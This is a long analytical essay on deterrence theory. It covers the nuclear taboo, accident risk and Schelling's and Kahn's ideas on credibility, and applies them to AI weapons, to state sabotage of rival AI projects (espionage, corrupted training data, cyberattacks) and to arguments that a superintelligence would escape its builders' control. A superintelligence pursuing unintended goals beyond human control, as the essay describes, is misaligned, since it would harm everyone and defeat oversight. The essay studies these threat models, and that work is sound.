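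Tannenwald also argues that the taboo created some of the practical obstacles in Korea. Only the officers who wanted to use the bomb found good targets for it. A Johns Hopkins research group reported in 1951 that there were many large targets, but that American forces had not trained to attack them with atomic weapons. She traces the lack of training partly to Truman's earlier reluctance to plan for using the bomb. She may be right, but if she can attribute every practical obstacle to an earlier moral objection, almost no record of a decision could count against her explanation.

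By the time of the Vietnam War, people closer to the centre of government shared the taboo. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1964 that he could not imagine a case in which he would consider nuclear weapons. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist who favoured small nuclear weapons, gave a talk to State Department planners. He described a device that would use a nuclear explosion to hurl metal projectiles, so that the target would suffer only conventional damage. The planners rejected it, even in a version where the nuclear explosion would take place inside the United States. They objected to setting off any nuclear explosion in war, wherever it happened and however little damage it did.

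Officials also had practical reasons for restraint, including the worry that nuclear attacks on North Vietnam would bring China into the war, although the military chiefs thought this risk was lower. In Tannenwald's reading, President Nixon had few moral scruples about the bomb. In 1969 his aides prepared a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam, possibly with nuclear strikes on its supply routes. He cancelled it after huge protests against the war. Tannenwald concludes that he probably did not share the taboo but had to deal with people who did.

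In the 1991 Gulf War the United States fought Iraq in open desert, where a small nuclear weapon could have destroyed troops or bunkers without killing many civilians. American and allied ships in the region carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons. President Bush had privately decided in December 1990 that he would not use them even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons, though his officials kept making vague nuclear threats. Tannenwald agrees that the Americans had little need for nuclear weapons because they were winning easily with conventional forces, but she asks why they saw nuclear weapons as a last resort. She thinks the taboo had led them to build the conventional alternatives in the first place.

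In a later article, Tannenwald describes how her opponents would respond. Some would say that a tradition of non-use simply reflects the interests of the most powerful countries. Others would accept that there is a taboo but call it an obviously rational convention, since the weapons are uniquely destructive and nobody can defend against them. That is a reasonable explanation of the restraint itself, but it doesn't explain Cohen's talk well. If the planners had cared only about the damage, they would have had little reason to reject an explosion on the other side of the world.

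Her account would be weaker if newly opened records showed leaders discussing the bomb only in terms of targets and cost, never right and wrong. It would be weaker still if a country used a small nuclear weapon against a defenceless enemy and met only mild protest. A survey experiment reported in *Atomic Aversion* found only a weak aversion among Americans, which already gives some reason to doubt how strongly the public objects.

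### A tradition based on reputation

"Taboo" may be too strong a word. People with a real taboo don't discuss breaking it, but nuclear powers have written plans for using their weapons. Goddard and Larkin note that during the 1961 Berlin crisis, advisers gave Kennedy a plan for four phases of escalation, ending in general nuclear war. Tannenwald accepts that the early norm was weaker than the word suggests, but keeps it because leaders themselves used the word.

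T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, prefers to call non-use a tradition. The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* summarises his argument that nuclear powers deter themselves because the effects of a nuclear attack are so horrible that any country that launched one would badly damage its reputation. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Paul uses "reputation" to mean esteem more than being known for carrying out threats. He thinks the norm grows out of self-interest and explains only part of the restraint.

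The tradition of non-use also affects countries without nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, Paul examines how these countries decide to attack nuclear ones. A government that expects its enemy not to use the bomb has less to fear from starting a war. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Paul also points to nuclear powers that lost such wars without using their bombs. The tradition that protects people from nuclear attack may therefore make some conventional wars more likely.

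Tannenwald and Paul would disagree most clearly about a leader who could use a nuclear weapon in complete secrecy. If reputation holds leaders back, as Paul argues, this leader should feel free to use it, but on Tannenwald's account a leader who thinks it wrong should still refuse. Tannenwald suspects that Nixon would have used small nuclear weapons in Vietnam if he could have hidden them as he hid the bombing of Cambodia, which fits Paul's explanation better than her own. McNamara is a better example for her. He insisted in 1997 that world opinion had nothing to do with his opposition to using the bomb in Vietnam, and that using it was neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable. But he was speaking about thirty years later, and Tannenwald herself finds it implausible that world opinion played no part.

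Real nuclear explosions are hard to hide, so nobody is likely to run this test. A more practical test is to look at cases where using the bomb would do little harm to a country's reputation, perhaps because its enemy is widely hated or its reputation is already bad. Paul's account implies that restraint should be weaker in these cases. If restraint were just as strong, something besides reputation would have to explain it.

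### Mueller: the great powers had already given up on war

In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, published in 1988 alongside Jervis's reply, John Mueller argues that both fear of the bomb and revulsion against it get too much credit. The claim that nuclear weapons prevented a third world war assumes that there would have been one without them, and Mueller sees no reason to assume this. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people. The only countries able to start another, the United States and the Soviet Union, had won that war and were fairly content with the results. Soviet leaders hoped to spread communism by revolution and subversion, and had never planned a war of conquest like Hitler's.

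Mueller argues that American industry would have deterred a Soviet invasion of Western Europe even without the bomb, which many people thought was the only thing preventing one. During the war, while fighting Germany and Japan, the United States had sent the Soviet Union supplies that included 409,526 trucks and 16 million pairs of boots. Stalin judged countries by their production and knew these figures. If he had seized Western Europe, he would have been in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, with large gains and no way to stop the Americans from arming themselves and coming back.

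In 1950 the United States had far more atomic weapons than the Soviet Union, but Stalin still approved, or at least allowed, the North Korean attack. Mueller thinks both sides learned from the war that followed how easily a small attack could grow into a big war. In his view, leaders hold back when they expect a fight to escalate to something unbearable, and it hardly matters whether that would be a nuclear war or another Second World War. He compares this to jumping from a building, where the fiftieth floor is more frightening to think about than the fifth, but few people who enjoy life will jump from either.

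Jervis replied first that most people in Germany and Japan survived the Second World War and many later prospered, whereas he doubted that a society could recover from a full nuclear war. His better reply was that the war ruined the countries that started it but not the Allies. In a conventional war, a country can hope to come out ahead, as the Soviet Union arguably did, or to win quickly, as Germany did in 1940 and Israel in 1967. Mueller's comparison of major conventional war to a jump from the fifth floor works only if all sides are hurt about equally badly, which did not happen in either world war.

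Mueller's longer argument is historical. Holland gave up competing to be a great power in 1713 and Sweden in 1721, although both then had larger armies than Britain. Before 1914 many educated Europeans still thought war was healthy and noble. The First World War persuaded most of them otherwise, and Mueller thinks Hitler was almost the only person left in Europe who would risk another. France and Germany fought each other for centuries but have had no interest in doing so since 1945. Nuclear weapons do not explain this very well, and they explain the long peace between Spain and Italy even less. Mueller (2020) makes a similar argument against those who credit American power with the decline of international war.

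Jervis agreed with much of this, including that the Soviet Union was basically satisfied and that modern countries had less to gain from war than their predecessors. But he noted that satisfied countries have fought before, because one country's efforts to protect itself can make its neighbour feel less safe. He thought nuclear weapons helped here, because neither country can see a major war as a way to become more secure if it would destroy them both.

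In her book, Tannenwald answers Mueller by pointing to the many smaller wars after 1945. If governments were willing to fight in Korea and Vietnam, a dislike of major war cannot explain why nuclear weapons were not used there. One could reply that commanders in those wars had little need for them because ordinary bombs worked well enough. The dam on the Yalu is only a single counterexample to that reply.

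Mueller names several developments that could upset his forecast. Another reckless fanatic could take over a major power, or an enormous crisis could break out in the middle of Europe. People could forget the Second World War, or governments could again come to believe that they can fight small wars with few losses. He admits that in some of these situations nuclear weapons would probably make a major war less likely, and calls them extra insurance against an unlikely disaster. That brings him closer to Jervis than his title suggests. His argument would suffer most from a major war between rich and apparently contented countries, or from the return of such wars after the great powers had given up their nuclear weapons, since he argues that the weapons were never needed to prevent them.

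### Luck

The explanations so far concern why leaders chose not to use the bomb, but a nuclear weapon can also go off by mistake. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has studied this possibility for much of his career. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book with the same title as Waltz's 1981 paper, he and Waltz debated whether the world should welcome more nuclear powers. Waltz argued that more may be better, while Sagan argued that more will be worse. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) summarises Sagan's reasons as accident, miscalculation and the biases of organisations.

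This objection challenges the assumption that what a sensible government wants is what happens. Waltz's argument shows that no sensible ruler would start a nuclear war. But the officers and technicians who guard, move and prepare to fire the weapons have their own habits and interests, and they can misread a signal or ignore a safety rule to get a job done. The French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has likewise argued that some nuclear crises ended safely because of luck rather than anyone's control.

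Jervis and Sagan are partly describing the same danger, that a crisis can get out of hand. During the Cuban crisis, Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had strayed over the Soviet Union, and remarked that there is always somebody "who doesn't get the word". Jervis uses the story to show that leaders are careful because they know about this danger. But leaders are careful only because the danger is real, so it may eventually lead to nuclear war. Caution can reduce the number of crises, but any crisis that occurs could still end in disaster.

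The long record of non-use is weaker evidence against the luck explanation than it seems. If the chance of nuclear use had been one per cent each year since 1945, the chance of avoiding it for all eighty-one years would still be about 44 per cent.

Waltz objected that people who warn about new nuclear states describe dangers anyone can imagine without showing that they are likely. He added that they expect new nuclear powers to do things that existing ones have not done. He also asked whom either side in a civil war would aim nuclear weapons at, and what it would gain. This is a reasonable question about deliberate attacks, but it does not help much with accidents, which can happen even if nobody would gain from them.

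Mueller (2018) is equally impatient, writing that people have predicted a nuclear catastrophe for almost three-quarters of a century, but "both we and the weapons are still here". This is some evidence against the view that disaster was close at hand in 1950, but weaker evidence against the view that a small yearly risk adds up over time. A severe enough catastrophe would also have left nobody to point out that the predictions had come true.

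Arms Control Wonk calls the debate an unfair fight, because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once. That is a good reason to worry, but it also means that no number of years without nuclear use can prove Sagan wrong, since luck could still run out the next year. Testing his view requires examining the incidents themselves. If investigators found that several independent safeguards were still working in each of the most frightening ones, luck would explain much less of the record. If they kept finding that only one switch or one officer's doubts had prevented an explosion, Waltz's careful rulers would deserve less of the credit.

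## How the claim is now made about artificial intelligence

People now make the claim about AI in three ways. Some executives of defence technology companies argue that if the United States has the best AI weapons, its enemies won't dare to start a war. These executives want the weapons built quickly. The other two versions come from people who want governments to hold back from building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some of them expect rival governments to sabotage any attempt to build it. Others argue that a superintelligence would destroy its builders along with everyone else, so no government that understood this would race to build one.

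### Better weapons than the enemy

Alexander Karp runs Palantir, an American company whose software helps armies choose targets and plan missions. In a New York Times essay, *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, Karp (2023) compared the choice about advanced AI with the one that faced the physicists who built the atomic bomb. Some technologists had called for a pause. Karp accepted that their fears had some justification, and he wanted barriers to limit how far AI programs could connect themselves to power grids, military networks and air traffic control. But he thought a halt would be a mistake because America's adversaries would carry on.

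His argument about peace takes up only a few sentences and is mainly an argument from retaliation. He wrote that a government can negotiate effectively if it can build the tools of force and credibly threatens to use them. He quoted Schelling's remark from the 1960s that "the power to hurt is bargaining power", and concluded that a durable peace often requires a credible threat of war. Karp and Zamiska (2025) repeated that conclusion in their book, *The Technological Republic*.

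The book also connects AI with older weapons. Karp and Zamiska recall that on the morning of the first nuclear test, Oppenheimer reportedly wondered whether such a destructive weapon might help bring lasting peace, as Nobel had hoped dynamite would. They believe that the atomic age is ending and that software will be this century's deterrent. They expect aircraft carriers and fighter jets to become accessories to software, and expect that drone swarms will soon be able to find and kill an enemy for a fraction of the cost of conventional weapons. In their view, the United States was spending far too little on AI. The Defense Department had requested $1.8 billion for it in 2024, about 0.2 per cent of its proposed $886 billion budget.

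The United States already has thousands of nuclear weapons, so Karp needs to explain why it should want another deterrent. In an interview that Fortune reported in August 2024, he said the nuclear deterrent had become less effective because the West was "very unlikely to use anything like a nuclear bomb", while its adversaries might. He argued that the two sides had similar technology but different morals, which gave the less scrupulous side a huge advantage. He also thought the United States would very likely have to fight China, Russia and Iran at the same time, and he wanted the Pentagon to develop autonomous weapons at full speed.

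Karp complains, in effect, that p has become too small in the inequality p × C > B. To use invented numbers, suppose an enemy would gain 10 from an attack. It would lose 1,000 in a nuclear reply, but it thinks the chance of one is only 1 in 200, so its expected loss is 5 and it attacks. It would lose just 40 in a drone reply, but it thinks the chance of one is 1 in 2, so its expected loss is 20 and it holds back. If Karp is right, AI weapons may deter better than nuclear weapons because they are less terrible, which is nearly the opposite of what Nobel hoped.

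Tannenwald partly credits moral revulsion with keeping nuclear weapons out of use since 1945, but Karp sees the same reluctance as a weakness if only one side feels it.

In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book on X. The post had 32 million views within days, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*. In the point about deterrence, Palantir claimed that nuclear deterrence is ending and that deterrence based on AI will replace it. The full text of that point appears in torre.news' *What’s in Palantir’s ‘Technofascist’ manifesto?*. Palantir added that somebody will build AI weapons in any case, so the only questions are who will build them and for what purpose.

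None of this obviously depends on terror. The extract from the book published by The Free Press, an American news site, is mostly about being stronger than the enemy, although the site's editors introduced it with a line they attributed to Nobel, that only terror will ever stop nations from beginning wars. Karp and Zamiska credit the long absence of war between great powers partly to American military supremacy, and think it would be unreasonable to credit a single weapon alone. Hartung (2025), in *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren't Just Greedy*, quotes their call for a new Manhattan Project so that the United States and its allies can "retain exclusive control" of the most sophisticated battlefield AI.

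Exclusive control means that only one side has the weapon. Nobel wanted both sides to be able to destroy each other, whereas Karp and Zamiska want one side to be far ahead, as in Gatling's sales text of 1863. A weaker enemy might then hold back not only because it fears punishment but also because it expects to lose.

Karp sometimes talks about fear. In the 2024 interview he asked whether Americans were "tough enough to scare our adversaries so we don't go to war". He wanted the president to tell other countries which lines they must not cross and then enforce them. But the passage he borrowed from Schelling comes from a discussion that separates the power to hurt from brute force. A government can use the power to hurt to make an enemy give way, by threatening something the enemy values, but with enough brute force it can take what it wants. Software that finds and kills soldiers mostly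 adds to brute force. It may well deter an attack, but by making defeat likely, as any good army does.

Karp's argument also doesn't require AI weapons to go unused. Armies already use such software. DW's *Palantir* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system, provided data for numerous airstrikes during the war against Iran. Karp wants to deter America's enemies from war, and he could say that using the software in one war makes the threat more believable in the next. He says less about what would restrain the United States if it gained exclusive control, though his remark about unequal morals suggests that he counts on American scruples.

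Like Gatling, Karp has a business interest in the argument. In 2023 he acknowledged that Palantir had a stake in the debate, and wrote that its interests and the country's were fundamentally aligned. One of his main examples of Silicon Valley failing the country is Google's decision in 2018 not to renew its Maven contract after employees protested. Palantir took on that work, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. His business interest doesn't make Karp insincere. At a conference in May 2024, he called students protesting against the war in Gaza the war activists and said "we are the peace activists".

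### Sabotage before a rival can finish

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one country tried to gain exclusive control of the most powerful AI, other governments would sabotage the project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which states are deterred from seeking AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage any attempt. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, and they propose ways to maintain it.

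States would sabotage a rival that tried to gain a "strategic monopoly", a lead so large that the others would be at its mercy. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the most likely route is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at a hundred times human speed. Ten thousand copies of it would do as much work as a million researchers. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year.

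The first state to develop advanced AI might find ways to disable its enemies' second-strike capability. AI might locate nuclear submarines at sea or mobile missile launchers on land, and a good enough missile defence could then stop whatever the enemy still managed to fire. The enemy would lose its nuclear deterrent without being attacked, so it has a strong reason to act before its rival develops the AI.

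The argument for acting early applies even if rivals don't know whether the builder can control its AI, because they would be in danger from the AI if the builder lost control, along with every other country, and from the builder if it didn't. By the same reasoning, a state should expect sabotage if any one of its rivals considers the risk unacceptable, even if the others would wait.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising AI projects from ordinary consumer services, if necessary by demanding inspections, and do not expect governments to attack every data centre. They recommend that the United States adopt AI weapons and manufacture its own drones, which Karp would also support. They list next-generation drones among inventions that might give one country sweeping advantages without changing the nuclear balance. They disagree with Karp about exclusive control of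 the most advanced AI, at least where that means superintelligence.

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the example of a proposal by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Satellites would easily spot the project's desert compound, and a large fraction of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. China would have no reason to wait until the project either succeeded or went out of control.

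Saboteurs could start quietly and become more aggressive if that failed:

| Step | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read a developer's internal messages or break into its employees' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Use insiders to corrupt the training data or the model itself, or make chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Delete code, or disable the cooling system or a nearby power plant |
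| Physical attack | Strike data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Saboteurs can use espionage to choose their targets. Hidden sabotage can then do a great deal of damage, because developers cannot easily predict how the training of a large AI will turn out even without interference, and they may blame a poor result on bad luck. The model for this is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and they want states to get better at cyberattacks so that nobody has to resort to missiles.

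Secrecy helps a government sabotage a rival's project, but the threat of sabotage can persuade the rival to abandon the project only if the rival knows about it. Each side's willingness to interfere therefore has to be common knowledge, even if individual operations stay secret. The paper also calls for governments to agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, so that one side doesn't mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

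They expect the standoff to be stable mainly because attacking a data centre is much easier than protecting it. Nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building it underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be difficult, and adding ten times as many chips later would be harder still. The data centre would also remain vulnerable to insiders and hackers, and rivals would have years to sabotage it during construction.

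A version of the deterrence inequality shows how easy sabotage has to be. Suppose a state gains B if it completes its project and loses C, the money and time it has spent, if a rival wrecks it. If p is the chance that the sabotage succeeds, the state does better to stay out when

p × C > (1 − p) × B

which is the same as p > B / (B + C). If dominance is worth nine times what the state would lose, p has to be above 90 per cent. Because the prize is so large, occasional sabotage is not enough, and the rivals must be able to stop the project nearly every time. Threats against other things the state values would raise C and so lower the required p, which helps to explain the last step in the table.

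MAIM deters partly through fear of retaliation, but successful sabotage also takes away what the rival hoped to gain. In Schaub's terms, MAIM combines denial with punishment. This may make the threat more credible than a threat of nuclear war, because a government that corrupts a rival's training data isn't committing suicide and may not even have to admit what it did.

The name is a deliberate reference to MAD, and so are several of the details. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, because a side that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres. They want data centres kept far from large cities, as the superpowers' missile silos were, and inspections in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly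 unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. Like MAD, the arrangement depends on rational participants, so governments would have to stop smugglers from supplying AI chips to extremist groups and rogue regimes.

Under MAD, however, a country retaliates after it is attacked, whereas under MAIM it has to sabotage a rival's superintelligence while the rival is still building it, because afterwards it might have no way to respond. This is closer to preventive war than to retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges the connection and notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so the example is not very encouraging for anyone who relies on sabotage.

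MAIM would not replace MAD, because nuclear powers would still be able to destroy each other. Its proponents don't want the standoff to last for decades. They hope states that want the benefits of better AI will accept inspections, and perhaps shared off-switches, to avoid sabotage. They have no confidence in a voluntary pause, because armed forces want many of the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

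### A race that destroys the winner

If a superintelligence would kill its builders, governments have a reason to stay out of the race even if nobody threatens to sabotage them. In his 2023 essay, Karp quoted this view from a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, but did not name him. Yudkowsky expected that if somebody built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions, everyone would die soon afterwards. He thought talk of an arms race was foolish, since all countries would live or die together.

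Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, set out the argument at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers adjust a huge collection of numbers until an AI behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into it directly, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the real goals to differ from the intended ones in ways that the engineers can't predict. They argue that a superintelligence, whatever the nationality of its builders, would then use the world's resources for its own purposes, and that people would be unable to stop it or to learn from the mistake and try again.

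Hendrycks and colleagues hold a similar view. They think a state that started an intelligence recursion at full speed would probably lose control of it, even with the best existing safeguards. Engineers usually make a technology safe by testing it and fixing what fails, but nobody could repeatedly test the later stages of a recursion without risking disaster.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman address people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. They argue that anyone who thinks the race is worth winning must believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, rivals have good reason to go to war to prevent it, and the system would be extremely dangerous if its owner lost control of it. This argument doesn't depend on extinction being certain, so it may persuade officials who find Yudkowsky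 and Soares too pessimistic.

These are arguments from futility, in which B, the gain from success, is negative. Whether B is actually negative depends on how likely the builder is to lose control and on what would happen to a country that chose not to build.

Suppose that winning the race is worth 10, that extinction costs 100, and that the builder loses control with probability r. If a country that stays out loses nothing, racing makes sense only when

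10 × (1 − r) − 100 × r > 0

so r must be below about 9 per cent. If staying out means defeat by a rival, at a cost of 50, the right-hand side becomes −50, and the country should race at any risk up to about 55 per cent. If its leaders consider defeat as bad as extinction, they should race at any risk short of certainty.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that understanding the danger would be enough to restrain governments. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and think that officials who feared falling behind might accept a risk of ten per cent or more. If several countries did so, it would amount to "global Russian roulette". They contrast this with the caution of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb, some of whom feared that it might set fire to the atmosphere. When Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how much risk they should accept, Compton said three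 in a million. Calculations put the risk lower, so the test went ahead.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that r is close to one for anything like today's methods, so even a government that dreads defeat should stay out. But the calculation assumes that the rival would keep control of its own AI. If it wouldn't, the people of a country that stays out die anyway, so each government needs the others to stop too. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence, with governments prepared to destroy a data centre that breaks it. MAIM also includes such attacks, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to carry them out in their own interest, without the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want to authorise them.

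Bloch's argument about great wars had the same form as the argument about superintelligence, since he threatened nobody and tried to show that such a war would ruin the winner too. He also set aside colonial campaigns, much as the argument about superintelligence doesn't apply to the less capable AI that Karp wants to put into drones.

Evidence about superintelligence is harder to get. Officers who disagreed with Bloch could look at the same rifle tests and grain figures. Yudkowsky and Soares have to infer how a far more capable system would behave from how engineers train current ones. If they are right, nobody could survive building one to check. A government deciding about superintelligence also has nothing as simple to count as Waltz's warheads, and its own experts may tell it that the danger is small.

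Bloch expected a terrible war to leave survivors who could learn from it, but nobody would survive the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Governments would have to accept the argument beforehand, and Bloch failed to persuade most of the governments of his time. Yudkowsky and Soares do not assume they will do better, which is partly why they want a ban that other countries can enforce against a government that remains unconvinced.

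## Whether a threat too terrible to carry out can deter

Karp said in 2024 that the West was very unlikely to use a nuclear bomb. He was describing a problem that strategists have argued about since the 1950s, which is that the more terrible a weapon is, the harder it is to believe that anyone would use it.

Take the inequality p × C > B again, and suppose that an attack would bring a gain (B) of 10.

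| Cost of the reply (C) | Chance the attacker gives it (p) | p × C | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 16 | Holds back |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | Attacks |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | Holds back |

A reply that inflicts a loss of 1,000 is fifty times as terrible as one that inflicts a loss of 20, but it deters less if the attacker thinks it 160 times less likely. Still, a terrible enough reply can deter even if the attacker thinks it unlikely. If the loss is 1,000, any probability above one in a hundred is enough, and if it is 100,000, any probability above one in ten thousand is enough. But if the attacker is certain the reply won't come, p is zero, so p × C is also zero and the threat doesn't deter, however large C is.

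Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the American air force, thought governments might behave this way. He wrote in 1960 that a small but certain punishment might best deter a criminal, but that nations "may be better deterred by a small risk of utter destruction". *Herman Kahn* (John Wohlstetter, 2010) reprints the remark. But nobody can measure such a risk. In the table, whether the attacker goes to war depends on whether it thinks the chance is 0.5 per cent or 2 per cent, and no government can know its enemy's estimate that precisely.

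An attacker's reasons for doubting that the victim would retaliate might depend on the attack. After an all-out attack, the victim has little left to save. Kahn thought that a president who calmed down for long enough would see that revenge could not undo the damage. After a smaller attack, perhaps on an ally, the victim's cities are still standing, and a nuclear reply would invite the enemy to destroy them. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling wrote that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether the United States would fire its missiles for France.

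### Letting chance decide

Suppose two people are in a rowing boat and one refuses to row. If the other threatens to capsize the boat and drown them both, the threat isn't believable. It becomes believable if he starts rocking the boat, because neither of them knows exactly how far it can lean.

Schelling (1980) used this example in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, to explain what he called a threat that leaves something to chance. The side making the threat tells the enemy, in effect, that "even I can't be altogether sure" what will happen. In a crisis both sides put their forces on alert, which makes it more likely that a false alarm or a panicking officer will start a war. Even if Soviet leaders were certain that no American president would ever choose all-out war over some small territory, they could still worry that their own aggression would set off a war that nobody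 had chosen.

On this view a small war also deters because it could become a nuclear one. Schelling compared the Western forces in Europe to a series of trip wires, each connected to a chance mechanism, so that the daily risk of nuclear war would rise as the enemy advanced from one wire to the next. If the defender has misjudged the enemy and it advances anyway, a one-in-twenty risk of general war still leaves a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding it. The threat also remains credible if the enemy survives, because surviving a risk once doesn't show that it was safe to take.

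The drawback is that the danger has to be real, and both sides share it. A government can't just announce that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that would start a total war if the wrong number came up. Nobody could switch it off until the enemy complied. At a risk of 1 per cent a week, the chance of war would reach about 10 per cent after ten weeks and 41 per cent after a year.

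The country making the threat also has to be willing to run the risk. Suppose a nuclear war would be a loss of 1,000 units to it, and giving up a territory a loss of 10. A 2 per cent chance of war is then an expected loss of 20, so it may prefer to give up the territory. The enemy can make the same calculation and wait for it to back down. If the threatener can still do so, each side waits for the other to give way. Schelling therefore recommended moves that the threatener can't take back, so that only the enemy's withdrawal can end the danger.

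The accidents that worry Sagan are what make this kind of threat believable, so a government that eliminated them would weaken its deterrent. Most people seem unwilling to accept a risk of accidents in exchange for a stronger deterrent. Kahn asked people to choose between a nuclear force that no enemy could destroy but that carried a 1 per cent risk of accidental war, and one that was safe from accidents but open to a clever attack. Wohlstetter notes that most chose the second.

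### The doomsday machine

Kahn described a machine that would raise p almost to certainty and C to its limit. Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*. For perhaps $10 billion, engineers would bury a device capable of killing everyone on Earth and connect it to a computer linked to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set off the device. No president would have to decide whether to retaliate, so the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could not hope that a president would be too afraid to do it.

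Kahn thought a doomsday machine looked like the ideal deterrent against a direct attack, barring coding errors. He then extended the idea to smaller offences. The Americans would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and the machine's computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. But the Soviets would rush to build their own machine with its own code, and the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side from building one.

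Kahn invented the machine to show what was wrong with relying on automatic annihilation. A government has to consider what happens if deterrence fails, and this machine would kill too many people and give nobody a chance to intervene. Suppose, for illustration, that without the machine there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a war that kills 200 million people, which is an average of 2 million deaths a year. If the machine cuts the chance to 0.1 per cent, preventing nine wars out of ten, but any failure kills all of the roughly three billion people alive in 1960, the average rises to 3 million deaths a year.

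Kahn had worried that some colonel would read about the Doomsday Machine and order one. To his surprise, everyone he discussed it with rejected it. He thought most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions to the point of surrender, than buy one. They were more comfortable with what he called a homicide pact, in which each country would automatically destroy the other. He saw little difference between the two, except that officials would be killed by the enemy's equipment instead of their own, which they preferred.

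An automatic threat also has to be public. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet leader installs a doomsday machine before telling anyone about it, and a rogue American commander triggers it. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked with Kahn at RAND, recalled that Kubrick took the machine's name and concept from Kahn.

### Smaller weapons

Karp proposes a less terrible threat that enemies will find easier to believe, and governments can try the same with nuclear weapons. The United States, China and Russia are all seeking "more usable" tactical nuclear weapons for regional wars, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026).

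A smaller weapon might also be easier to justify. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan allows that limited strikes on remote military bases might avoid targeting civilians and might conceivably do less harm than they prevented. If so, a decent leader could sincerely threaten them. But a leader who is more willing to threaten such a strike is also more willing to carry it out, and the enemy may fire back. Schelling thought that introducing a new kind of weapon into a limited war would raise the chance of a total one. An attacker may therefore fear a small nuclear weapon mainly because it could lead to the use of large ones.

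The philosopher David Lewis (1986) thought governments faced a nasty choice between relying on mutual destruction and preparing nuclear forces they might really use. Supporters of each policy accused the other side of risking massacres, both of foreigners and of their own people, and Lewis thought both sides were right.

Kahn preferred not to rely on nuclear threats for every quarrel. He wanted "safe-looking" conventional forces for minor and moderate provocations, and the ability to fight and survive a larger war. In an article of February 1960, he pointed out a threat the Americans hardly knew they had. If the Soviets humiliated them over West Berlin, which lay deep inside communist East Germany, the United States would probably double its military spending to around $100 billion a year. The Soviets would have gained half a city but would face a far stronger enemy. This threat is easy to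 believe because carrying it out wouldn't be suicidal, but it would be expensive and do little for the Berliners.

### Binding a leader in advance

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observed that governments sometimes threaten war sincerely and then change their minds. They can try to prevent this by limiting their own choices beforehand, as countries with automatic tariffs do. An army can burn the bridges behind it so that the enemy knows it can't retreat. A government can station troops in an ally's country, where an invader would have to kill them, making it hard for the government to stay out of the war. The government can then leave the next move to its opponent, as with the trip wire described in *Credible Commitments*. A leader can also stake so much reputation on a promise that breaking it would be worse than fighting.

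These methods are better suited to stopping an enemy from starting something than to making him undo it. Schelling compared deterrence to a driver parking her car across a road, which leaves the other driver to decide whether to crash. If his car is already blocking the road and she wants him to move it, she has to commit herself to a collision, which is harder to arrange.

All of these methods take away some of a leader's freedom to reconsider. A leader who can't back down from a threat that turns out to be unwise also can't back down when the enemy has misunderstood it, or when the attack came from an ally or a general that the enemy can't control. If both sides bind themselves to incompatible demands, as in Kahn's two criminal codes, neither can give way. Troops abroad leave more room for judgment than a doomsday machine, so they are less certain to trigger a nuclear reply.

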